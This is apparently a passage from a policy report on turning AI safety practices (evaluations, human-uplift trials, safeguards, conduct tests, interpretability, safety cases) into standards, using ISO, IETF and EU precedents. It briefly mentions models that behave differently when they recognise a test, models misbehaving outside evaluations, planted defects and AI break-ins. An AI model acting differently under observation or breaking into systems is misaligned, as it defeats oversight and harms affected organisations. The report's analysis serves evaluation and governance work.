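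The procedure has some good features. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the September guidelines. After the training team writes its case, a colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in it, and the team must reply. Several senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If somebody finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must start pausing the affected training runs. However, everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, which has a great deal of money at stake.

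The field has not agreed on which arguments and evidence would make such a case convincing. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI example in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on test evidence, with no argument linking the two. Suppose, for example, that a model fails all 50 hacking tasks its testers set. By the rule of three, it might still succeed at up to 6% of similar tasks. Concluding that it would also fail at different tasks, or with better tools, requires an argument about how the 50 tasks relate to real attacks, and specialists have not agreed on one.

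Feakins and colleagues also object that AI researchers mostly base their safety arguments on tests of a finished model. Aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and a test flight without a crash is only a small part of the evidence. OpenAI's guidelines partly meet this objection because they start during training. These critics come from the discipline whose methods they recommend, so unsurprisingly they want AI companies to follow it more closely. But companies justify safety cases by pointing to their use in nuclear power and aviation, and that justification is weak if the companies leave out most of what those industries do.

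Others have suggested turning arguments that work into fixed standards. Feakins and colleagues reject this because a safety case is supposed to let each developer argue from its own circumstances. The disagreement is somewhat premature, because no AI safety case has yet been through enough real releases to show that its argument works. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expects it to be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexities emerge at each level of capability. A safety case also cannot be stronger than its evidence, which for AI comes largely from the evaluations and conduct tests described above.

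### Grades for the technical practices

The grades below rate each practice as a way to decide whether a model is safe enough. They are judgments, and a panel of specialists might raise or lower several of them by one step.

| Test | Capability evaluations | Trials with people | Safeguards against misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioner consensus | Partial. Developers and regulators want them but disagree about which tests and scores matter | Partial. Researchers agree on random assignment but not on how much help is too much | Partial. All twelve published frameworks cover them, but nobody has agreed how well they must work |
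| Validated measure | Fail. Scores change with the wording and the counting rule, and a half-hearted test gives a reassuring result | Partial. They measure help to people directly, but the largest had only nine successes | Partial. An assessor can count blocked requests but not the harm prevented |
| Stable threat | Partial. Testers can repeat them on each model, but new abilities may need new tests | Fail. A better model can overturn a reassuring result before the researchers publish it | Partial. Attackers adapt, but several layers give some protection |
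| Operational track record | Partial. They have led to real decisions, but nobody knows how many dangers they miss | Partial. There has been one large public trial and a few small ones | Partial. They face constant use, but there are no reliable public counts of failures |
| Technology readiness | Pass. Large developers run them routinely | Partial. Specialists have run them at full scale | Pass. Large developers use them every day |

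| Test | Tests of conduct | Interpretability | Safety cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioner consensus | Partial. Developers use them but have no agreed set of situations or acceptable rate | Partial. Researchers share the aim but dispute the methods, and whether it is time for guidelines | Partial. Interest is wide, but AI researchers and safety engineers disagree about what a case should contain |
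| Validated measure | Fail. Training on similar cases improves the score without improving separate audits | Fail. It has helped to find a planted defect, but nobody knows how many it misses | Fail. There is no tested way to tell a sound case from a persuasive one |
| Stable threat | Fail. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in use | Fail. A method that works on one model may not work on the next | Partial. Authors can list their assumptions and reopen the case when one fails |
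| Operational track record | Partial. They have exposed real problems, but models have misbehaved outside them | Fail. There is no count of real problems caught and missed | Partial. The record is long in other industries and very short in AI |
| Technology readiness | Pass. Large developers run them on new models | Fail. It is still mostly a research method | Partial. OpenAI has started to use them on live projects |

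None of the six practices is ready for a result duty, because none has a measure that passes, and none is ready to be a required technical method. A process rule needs a pass on consensus, and none of them has one. Safeguards come closest, since they fall short only on consensus. A narrower rule on safeguards would probably pass on consensus too. For instance, it could require companies that run models on their own servers to test their safeguards before each release and keep the results, without specifying which safeguards to use or what share of requests they must block.

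Safety cases are worth testing further before anyone requires them. An assessor could give the same case to two panels that do not confer and see whether they reach the same decision. The assessor could also plant a serious error in a copy of the case, such as a test result from the wrong version of the model, and count how many reviewers find it. If few do, the reviews offer little protection.

### What developers could already have to report

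Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems in AI risk management into three groups: those where experts disagree about the science, those where AI practice does not fit established risk frameworks, and those where companies fail to follow accepted practices. Safety cases have problems of the first two kinds. Poor reporting of tests is mostly a problem of the third kind, where rules can help more.

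Reporting is poor. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite an index that gave AI developers an average of 40 out of 100 for transparency in 2025. No major developer adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, which readers need to know to interpret a result like the 1% that Kutasov and colleagues obtained. Outsiders could not reproduce the main safety findings even for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that came with a technical report, a risk assessment and independent evaluations.

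Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a remedy for NeurIPS, a leading conference on machine learning. Authors would list every safety claim in their paper, its scope and the material needed to check it. They would have to separate a description, such as "the model refused 94% of these requests", from a judgment that the model is safe enough. There would be three levels of disclosure:

- **Public.** Authors release enough for anybody to repeat the test, and can draw conclusions from it in the normal way.
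- **Controlled.** If release would be dangerous, a confidential panel or approved auditors examine the material, and the conclusions carry some qualifications.
- **Restricted.** If even confidential review is impossible, authors may mention the result as background but cannot use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or ready for release.

The last level is the most useful idea in the proposal, because a company would lose something by keeping information secret. It also addresses the usual objection that publishing tests for biological weapons would be reckless. The main limitation is that NeurIPS can only set conditions for papers submitted to it, while companies make most of their important safety claims in their own documents. A regulator could apply the same three levels to those documents.

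For trials with people, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 draft guidelines, many adapted from medicine, psychology and economics. Researchers should register their plans in advance, fix the version of the model, check whether the comparison group is secretly using AI, and report the size of an effect and its uncertainty. They should also name the people, the task and the period that a finding covers. Researchers need such rules partly because RAND, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute use "uplift", the usual word for the help a model gives, to mean different things.

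Hong and colleagues already did much of this. They registered the trial and asked participants about forbidden AI use. Four people in the internet group admitted to it, and leaving them out did not change any conclusion. But the researchers did not keep the models fixed. Participants got new ones as they came out, which is closer to real life but makes it harder to tell which model a result applies to.

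One of the guidelines asks researchers to claim a new effect only if the p-value is below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, to prevent false alarms in a young field. This would make trials more expensive. One like Hong and colleagues' would need about 760 people per group, instead of 440, to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The stricter threshold may be the wrong tradeoff for safety research, because missing a danger can do more harm than a false alarm. The guidelines are meant as a starting point, and their authors acknowledge that nobody has shown that following them improves research.

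A committee could therefore leave out the strict p-value and require the basics. For every test or trial that a company uses to justify a release, it would have to:

1. record the plan, including what counts as success, before seeing any results
2. identify the exact version of the model and the safeguards that were switched on
3. report the number of tries, the counting rule and every result, including unwelcome ones
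4. disclose whether the model's training included similar cases
5. give outside reviewers the material they need to repeat the test, in confidence if necessary.

Medical researchers have worked under similar rules for years, and AI developers already have the information they would need to record. Because these rules are record-keeping duties, they only need to produce records that outsiders can use. A regulator could check this by giving a company's report to a separate team and seeing whether that team gets about the same score.

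The committee should leave out any figure for how much risk is acceptable. A trial can measure the share of novices who complete a dangerous task with a model's help, but keeping that share to 5% or less would not show that the model is safe. The harm also depends on how many people would try and how much damage one success could do, which the trial does not measure. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 6.6% of the people who had the internet but no AI succeeded, which is already above a 5% limit.

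## Choosing the kind of document, and acting before a practice is ready

Besides codifying an immature practice anyway or waiting, a committee can publish a survey of what firms do, recommend a method for a few years, or let some firms try the practice under supervision. Standards bodies and regulators already have types of document for these purposes, each with its own conditions for when it can be used.

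### The four documents of ISO and IEC

ISO and IEC put a single set of procedures into force on 5 October 2026 (ISO, 2026). Under these procedures, a committee can choose from four main kinds of document (ISO/IEC, 2026).

| Document | When a committee may use it | Votes needed to publish | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical report | To publish information, such as a survey. It may not contain requirements or even recommendations | More than half of the active members voting | Up to five years at first, then renewable without limit |
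| Publicly available specification (PAS) | The market urgently needs something | More than half of the active members voting | Six years at most, after which the committee must convert it or it lapses |
| Technical specification | The subject is still under development, or a draft standard failed to win enough support | Two-thirds of the active members voting | Up to five years at first, then renewable without limit |
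| International standard | The members have reached consensus on a full draft | Two-thirds of the active members voting, with no more than a quarter of all votes against | Up to five years at first, then renewable without limit |

If a draft standard fails with twenty votes in favor and ten against, the committee can put a revised draft to the vote as a technical specification, for which the same result would be enough. Sixteen votes to fourteen would be enough for a publicly available specification (PAS).

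A committee can also study a technology that is "not yet sufficiently mature" without promising to produce a document. If the committee makes no formal proposal within 24 months, the central office cancels the project.

These conditions concern how urgent the need is, how far the subject has developed and how many countries agree. None requires evidence that the practice works. One rule does encourage testing. The central office cancels a draft that takes more than 36 months to reach its final vote (a full standard can get one extension of up to a year), but time spent on trials of a measure across several laboratories doesn't count.

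The documents' lifetimes matter as much as the votes. From May 2027, committees will give each document a "stability date", the date until which they expect it to stay unchanged. These dates will replace ISO's regular reviews. A committee on a fast-moving subject can pick a date one year away and bring it forward if something happens. But when it confirms a text, it can set the next date as much as 12 years ahead. If the text depends on a single assumption of a kind that lasts ten years on average, that assumption has only about a 30% chance of surviving those 12 years (e^(−12/10)). Of the four kinds of document, only the PAS expires unless somebody acts to keep it.

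### Two implementations and operating experience

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the rules computers follow to exchange data online, does ask for evidence. Its 1996 procedure, RFC 2026, had three levels of standard. A Proposed Standard needed a stable, well-reviewed design, but usually no working software. To become a Draft Standard, it needed at least two implementations from different code bases that worked together. The top level required widespread use.

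*Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (RFC 6410; Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011) merged the upper two levels into one, called Internet Standard. To reach it, a specification must now have at least two independent implementations that work together, wide use and good operating experience. It must also have no known errors that would stop a new implementation from working with existing ones, and no unused features that make it much harder to implement. If the technology needs a patent licence, at least two users must have obtained one separately.

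Requiring two implementations is a good test of a text because it shows whether strangers who read it will build the same thing. Two outside firms could test a written safety procedure the same way.

The IETF's experience with its own maturity levels is less encouraging. Most specifications stayed at the lowest level, and people built much of the internet on them anyway. A provisional label therefore does little to stop people from treating a document as final. RFC 2026 also required an annual review of specifications that had spent two years below the top level, but the IETF did not carry out the reviews. Housley and colleagues dropped the requirement, noting that nobody had seen any ill effects from the missed reviews.

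That should give a safety regulator little comfort. When two programs interpret an internet standard differently, they fail to connect and users complain, but if two AI companies interpret a safety test differently, each still reports a score and the difference is likely to go unnoticed.

The IETF is consolidating its procedural documents. According to *Process Document Consolidation (procon)*, a new text of the standards process had reached its working group's last call for comments in July 2026. An earlier IETF draft shows that this text would replace RFC 2026, RFC 6410 and several related documents.

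### Available and emerging techniques

EU law on industrial pollution has a separate category for techniques that are not ready. The Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010 calls a technique "available" if it has been developed on a scale that allows the relevant industry to use it under economically and technically viable conditions. An "emerging" technique is a novel one that, if developed commercially, could protect the environment better than the best available techniques, or equally well at lower cost.

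Best available techniques and emerging techniques have different legal effects. The European Commission publishes the emission levels that plants achieve with the best available techniques. Authorities must normally set permit limits that keep emissions within those levels, and existing plants have four years to comply. A plant can use any technique that meets the limits. The reference documents also list emerging techniques, but plants don't have to adopt them. The directive originally let an authority relax a plant's limits for up to nine months so that the plant could test an emerging technique. Afterwards the plant had to stop using the technique or reach the normal emission levels with it. A 2024 amendment lengthened the test period.

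This arrangement would suit AI well. A regulator could list interpretability and safety cases as emerging practices, and give companies that try them some relief from other paperwork for a fixed period. The relief should not cover safeguards. Authorities can usually measure and bound the damage from a plant that exceeds its limits for a few months, but nobody can put a comparable limit on the damage from a dangerous model.

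### From ISO/PAS 21448 to ISO 21448

One practice from the car industry recently moved up through ISO's levels of document. Carmakers already had a standard, ISO 26262, for hazards caused by electronic failures, but it did not cover hazards from a system that works as designed. For example, a radar may mistake a metal bridge for a stopped car and trigger the brakes on an open road. Engineers call the absence of unreasonable risk from such hazards "safety of the intended functionality".

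ISO published ISO/PAS 21448 on this subject in January 2019. In it, ISO asked developers to look for the conditions that trigger such behaviour, improve the design, and then test it in both situations they knew to be dangerous and ones they had not thought of. The document was mainly for driver assistance, where a person still supervises the car. Developers could also apply it to more automated cars, but ISO warned that such cars might need further measures.

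The full standard, ISO 21448, followed in June 2022 and also covered higher levels of automation. By then, carmakers and their suppliers had been able to use the provisional text for more than three years. The committee also had a deadline for deciding what to do with that text.

The promotion shows that a committee could agree on the process, but it is not evidence that the process prevents crashes. Even the full standard leaves developers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk, because the committee could not justify a figure. A standard for frontier AI could likewise codify a process without setting risk thresholds.

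### Who should write the early drafts

Roberts and Ziosi would confine traditional standards bodies to well-established problems rather than have them attempt provisional documents on fast-moving subjects. They considered two alternatives. The first was for new organisations to replace these bodies, as the IETF did for the internet after ISO's own attempt at internet standards had little success. But companies had a commercial reason to cooperate on the internet, because they need their products to connect with one another. They have less reason to write demanding safety standards unless somebody presses them to. The second alternative was for ISO and its partners to make more use of fast procedures and technical specifications. Roberts and Ziosi thought this could weaken the consensus that gives the documents their authority, and would still be slower than industry groups and government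 AI institutes.

They would prefer the traditional bodies to write general rules on process and management, and the faster groups to supply the detail, such as the tests a company should run.

Their 50 interviews give good reasons to doubt that a traditional committee can keep up. One participant estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the procedures. ISO's quickest standards take 18 months to write, so an expert who joined at the start might not reach that point until the work was finished. Attempts to include more people also slowed the drafting, because newcomers reopened questions that the committee had almost settled. Interviewees also worried that a certificate for a language model could lose its value soon after being issued, because the model keeps changing. Some thought it would be better to certify the organisation.

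The case study, fairness in language models, is harder to generalise from because fairness depends on values and national law. For example, under an American rule of thumb, an employer that hires half of its male applicants may be discriminating if it hires fewer than 40% of its female applicants. One interviewee noted that a system built to this rule would be illegal in Britain. Experts on biological weapons don't have that problem, since no government wants a model to help terrorists make such weapons. They would still have to agree on how small the risk should be, which also depends on values. The difficulty with speed applies to both subjects.

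Roberts and Ziosi warn that companies can capture fast procedures more easily because these get less scrutiny. The proposed partners add to this risk, since an industry consortium is made up of companies. ISO's new adoption process makes the problem more pressing. ISO members can now turn an outside document into an international standard with a four-week vote on whether to start and a 12-week vote on the text. If the text needs immediate technical changes, the quick route ends, so members can accept or reject what a consortium wrote but can't improve it without going back to the ordinary procedure.

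Interpretability is about as immature as any practice that developers use. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the AI company Martian, argue that this is a reason to start drafting guidelines now. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of how a neural network performed the same task. A third study found both explanations partly right, but the first two studies had used methods too different to compare directly. With an agreed list of checks, readers might have seen the problem sooner.

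Lan and colleagues propose modest checks. Researchers should run a method on a randomised model, where it ought to find nothing, and report its failures as well as its successes. Anyone could propose changes to the guidelines on a public platform, much as on Wikipedia, but would have to support them with evidence. Lan and colleagues want the guidelines to set only minimum requirements, and they warn that nobody should adopt or trust the resulting system of audits until people have tested and refined it in practice.

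The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Roberts and Ziosi do not object to nimble groups writing early drafts, and Lan and colleagues do not want ISO to publish their early drafts. The remaining disagreement depends largely on how much harm delay would do, how easily the text can be revised and whether anyone has to follow it.

Delaying boiler rules was deadly because people were dying from a fault that engineers already understood. Waiting for interpretability guidelines mostly wastes researchers' time, as long as nobody relies on interpretability alone to keep a model safe. Waiting for incident reporting rules is worse, because without them an organisation that an AI model has broken into may not find out for months.

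Ease of revision matters more in AI than in most fields. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which is about insuring AI systems, that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would double nine times, or grow 512-fold, during a 36-month drafting project. The trend may slow, but even one doubling a year would make tasks eight times as long by the end of the project. It is therefore much safer to name tests on a web page that its editors can correct the same day than in a standard or a statute.

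A mistake in a voluntary text also does less damage, at least in theory. A researcher who follows a bad guideline may lose a week, while a bad law costs every firm money until the legislature repeals it. But voluntary texts tend to become compulsory, as the password formula did. An early draft should therefore state on its first page what evidence is missing, so that a buyer or judge will see it.

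Insurers offer a middle route between voluntary standards and legal requirements. American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to address electrical hazards, and Trout and colleagues want similar bodies to write detailed standards for AI agents and update them as incidents reveal new problems. An insurer can change its conditions when a policy is renewed, which is much faster than amending a law. The lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in this market. The proposal also suits ordinary losses better than catastrophes, for which their report expects that governments and special institutions will have to step in.

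### Four projects under way

In June 2026 an American standards developer, INCITS, was still recruiting people to write a framework for the risks particular to frontier AI (project INCITS 594202x). ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invites industry, government, academia and civil society to take part. The framework is to cover all of risk management. It is sensible to codify naming a responsible executive or documenting models, but premature to codify thresholds. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, has welcomed the project, so it will be important for enough people from outside the industry to take part.

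The Appia Foundation would supply the more detailed layer. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI helped to found Appia, which the Linux Foundation hosts. Appia plans to write modular specifications that turn international standards into criteria an assessor can apply. This is close to the division of labour that Roberts and Ziosi recommend, though OpenAI is helping to set criteria on which it will itself be assessed. Interviewees had told Roberts and Ziosi that OpenAI was largely absent from traditional standards work, but OpenAI now reports that it takes part in ISO and IEC's joint committee on AI.

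Most of these tests have no validated measure, which will be a problem for Appia. Luis Aranda, an economist at the OECD, made the same point at a 2026 conference on AI standards, saying that standards "tell you what good looks like" but not how to measure it (White, *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*). Two assessors following the same specification can ask the same questions and still both be wrong about the risk.

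Making a law depend on standards that do not exist yet can put its timetable at risk, as the EU's AI Act shows. The Commission asked the European standards bodies to deliver standards for high-risk systems (those used in hiring or medicine, for example) by April 2025, and they missed the date. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for these systems. White reports that at the 2026 conference some organisations in the EU were arguing that they could not comply effectively without the promised standards. The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail to deliver. A legislature that expects delays could go further and make each duty start a fixed period after the standard appears, with a simpler interim rule until then so that slow drafting does not become a way to put off the law.

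The White House has set the shortest deadline. On 3 December 2026 it announced that minimum standards for internal controls at the companies in its voluntary accord are due by 31 January 2027. Nobody can validate a new measure in 59 days, but the drafters could require each company to name a responsible executive, keep and search logs of what its models do, document each model, and decide in advance whom to tell when something goes wrong. They should leave out any figure for acceptable risk. They should also set an end date so that standards written this quickly do not stay in force for years.

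### Matching the scorecard to a document

The scorecard can show which kind of document a practice is ready for. No standards body uses the procedure below, and its time limits are judgments.

1. Divide the practice into clauses and grade each one separately, because a duty to keep records may be ready long before the test it records.
2. Find the row in the table that fits the grades.
3. Set an expiry date from the assumption most likely to fail first.
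4. Before publishing, write down what would trigger an early review and what would lead to withdrawal.

| Scorecard result | Document | Who has to follow it | Longest first term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every grade that this kind of rule needs | Full standard | Everyone, if a law refers to it | Five years |
| No fails, but at least one grade too low | Technical specification | Firms that choose to, or whose customers or insurers insist | Two years |
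| A fail on the measure, threat or track record, and the danger is urgent | PAS | Volunteers, who report their results | One year |
| A fail on consensus or readiness, or any fail without urgency | Technical report | Nobody | No fixed term |

Interpretability belongs in the last row because it is not ready. A technical report could list the checks Lan and colleagues propose without implying that a model that passes them is safe.

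For the expiry date, suppose that assumptions of a certain kind last L years on average and are equally likely to fail in any year. The time for which one has an 80% chance of lasting is then:

−L × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22 × L

An assumption that lasts nine years on average supports a two-year term, but one that lasts a year on average supports less than three months. No committee can work that fast, so the shorter-lived assumption belongs in a separate list that somebody can update quickly.

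Expiry should happen by default, since the IETF's missing reviews show how easily people forget a review that has no consequences. But boiler inspection should not lapse just because a committee failed to meet. When a detailed clause expires, firms should fall back on a broader duty, such as using the best method they can show to be effective. Duties to keep records can continue until somebody repeals them. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees remarked that some standards-makers see every problem as one for ISO to solve, so the people who wrote a document should not be the only ones to decide whether to renew it.

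A law that refers to a young standard should suspend the duty to follow it as soon as the standards body or the regulator announces a serious fault. Withdrawal by the standards body can take too long. An ISO committee must formally decide to withdraw a document, with a ballot of at least six weeks if it votes by correspondence. It can issue a quick correction only for an error or ambiguity introduced during drafting, not for information that has gone out of date. If a statute names a particular edition, firms may still have to follow it after ISO has withdrawn it.

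### Reporting incidents

Broad incident reporting partly meets each of the five tests, but legislators can already enact a narrower duty to report a model's break-ins to other people's systems, and to keep and search the logs that would reveal them.

The rest belongs in a technical specification with a two-year term. It would cover other kinds of incident, near misses, how often to search the logs and how to count the runs searched. Companies could follow it voluntarily, and insurers or large customers could require it.

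The drafters could name two triggers for an early review. One is a serious incident that the definition leaves out, as California's definition left out the Hugging Face hack. The other is a company missing many of the fake incidents that an assessor plants in its logs. A company that finds all 30 planted incidents could still be missing about 10% of similar ones (3/30), so a company that finds only 20 clearly has a problem. If several companies do equally badly, the specification may be at fault.

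After two years, the regulator should check how the reports have been used. If they have helped to warn another company, fix a safeguard or correct a test, the committee can narrow the specification to the kinds of report that were useful and propose it as a full standard. If nobody has used them, the wider specification should lapse, while the legal duty to report break-ins stays.

### Capability evaluations

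Capability evaluations pass on readiness but fail on the measure, and the danger is urgent, so they fit a PAS with a one-year term. The PAS would describe how to run and report a test but set no pass mark. OpenAI's list of what an evaluation should disclose is a reasonable start. It includes the system tested, the tools it could use, the methods for drawing out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results.

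The test questions should go in a separate list, because they go out of date fastest. Suppose the hardest tasks on the list are ten times as long as the longest tasks that current models can complete. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, they will be able to complete the hardest ones in about 13 months (4 × log₂10). A government AI institute or another technical body could replace the easiest tasks every quarter and keep some of the list secret so that developers cannot train on it.

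Before the PAS can become a technical specification, two teams that did not write it should test the same model from the written instructions alone. If each team draws its own 200 tasks from the same pool and the model succeeds at about half of them, a gap of up to 10 percentage points between their scores could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 tasks each, a gap of more than about 3 points would suggest the teams had read the instructions differently.

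The committee should hold an early review if rewording the questions changes the results, or if a leading model completes nearly every task. It should withdraw a test if companies' scores on it improve while their scores on the secret tasks do not, or if a large enough trial with people shows that the score does not predict how much a model helps them. Companies would still have to report which tests they ran and what they found, including the results of any withdrawn test.
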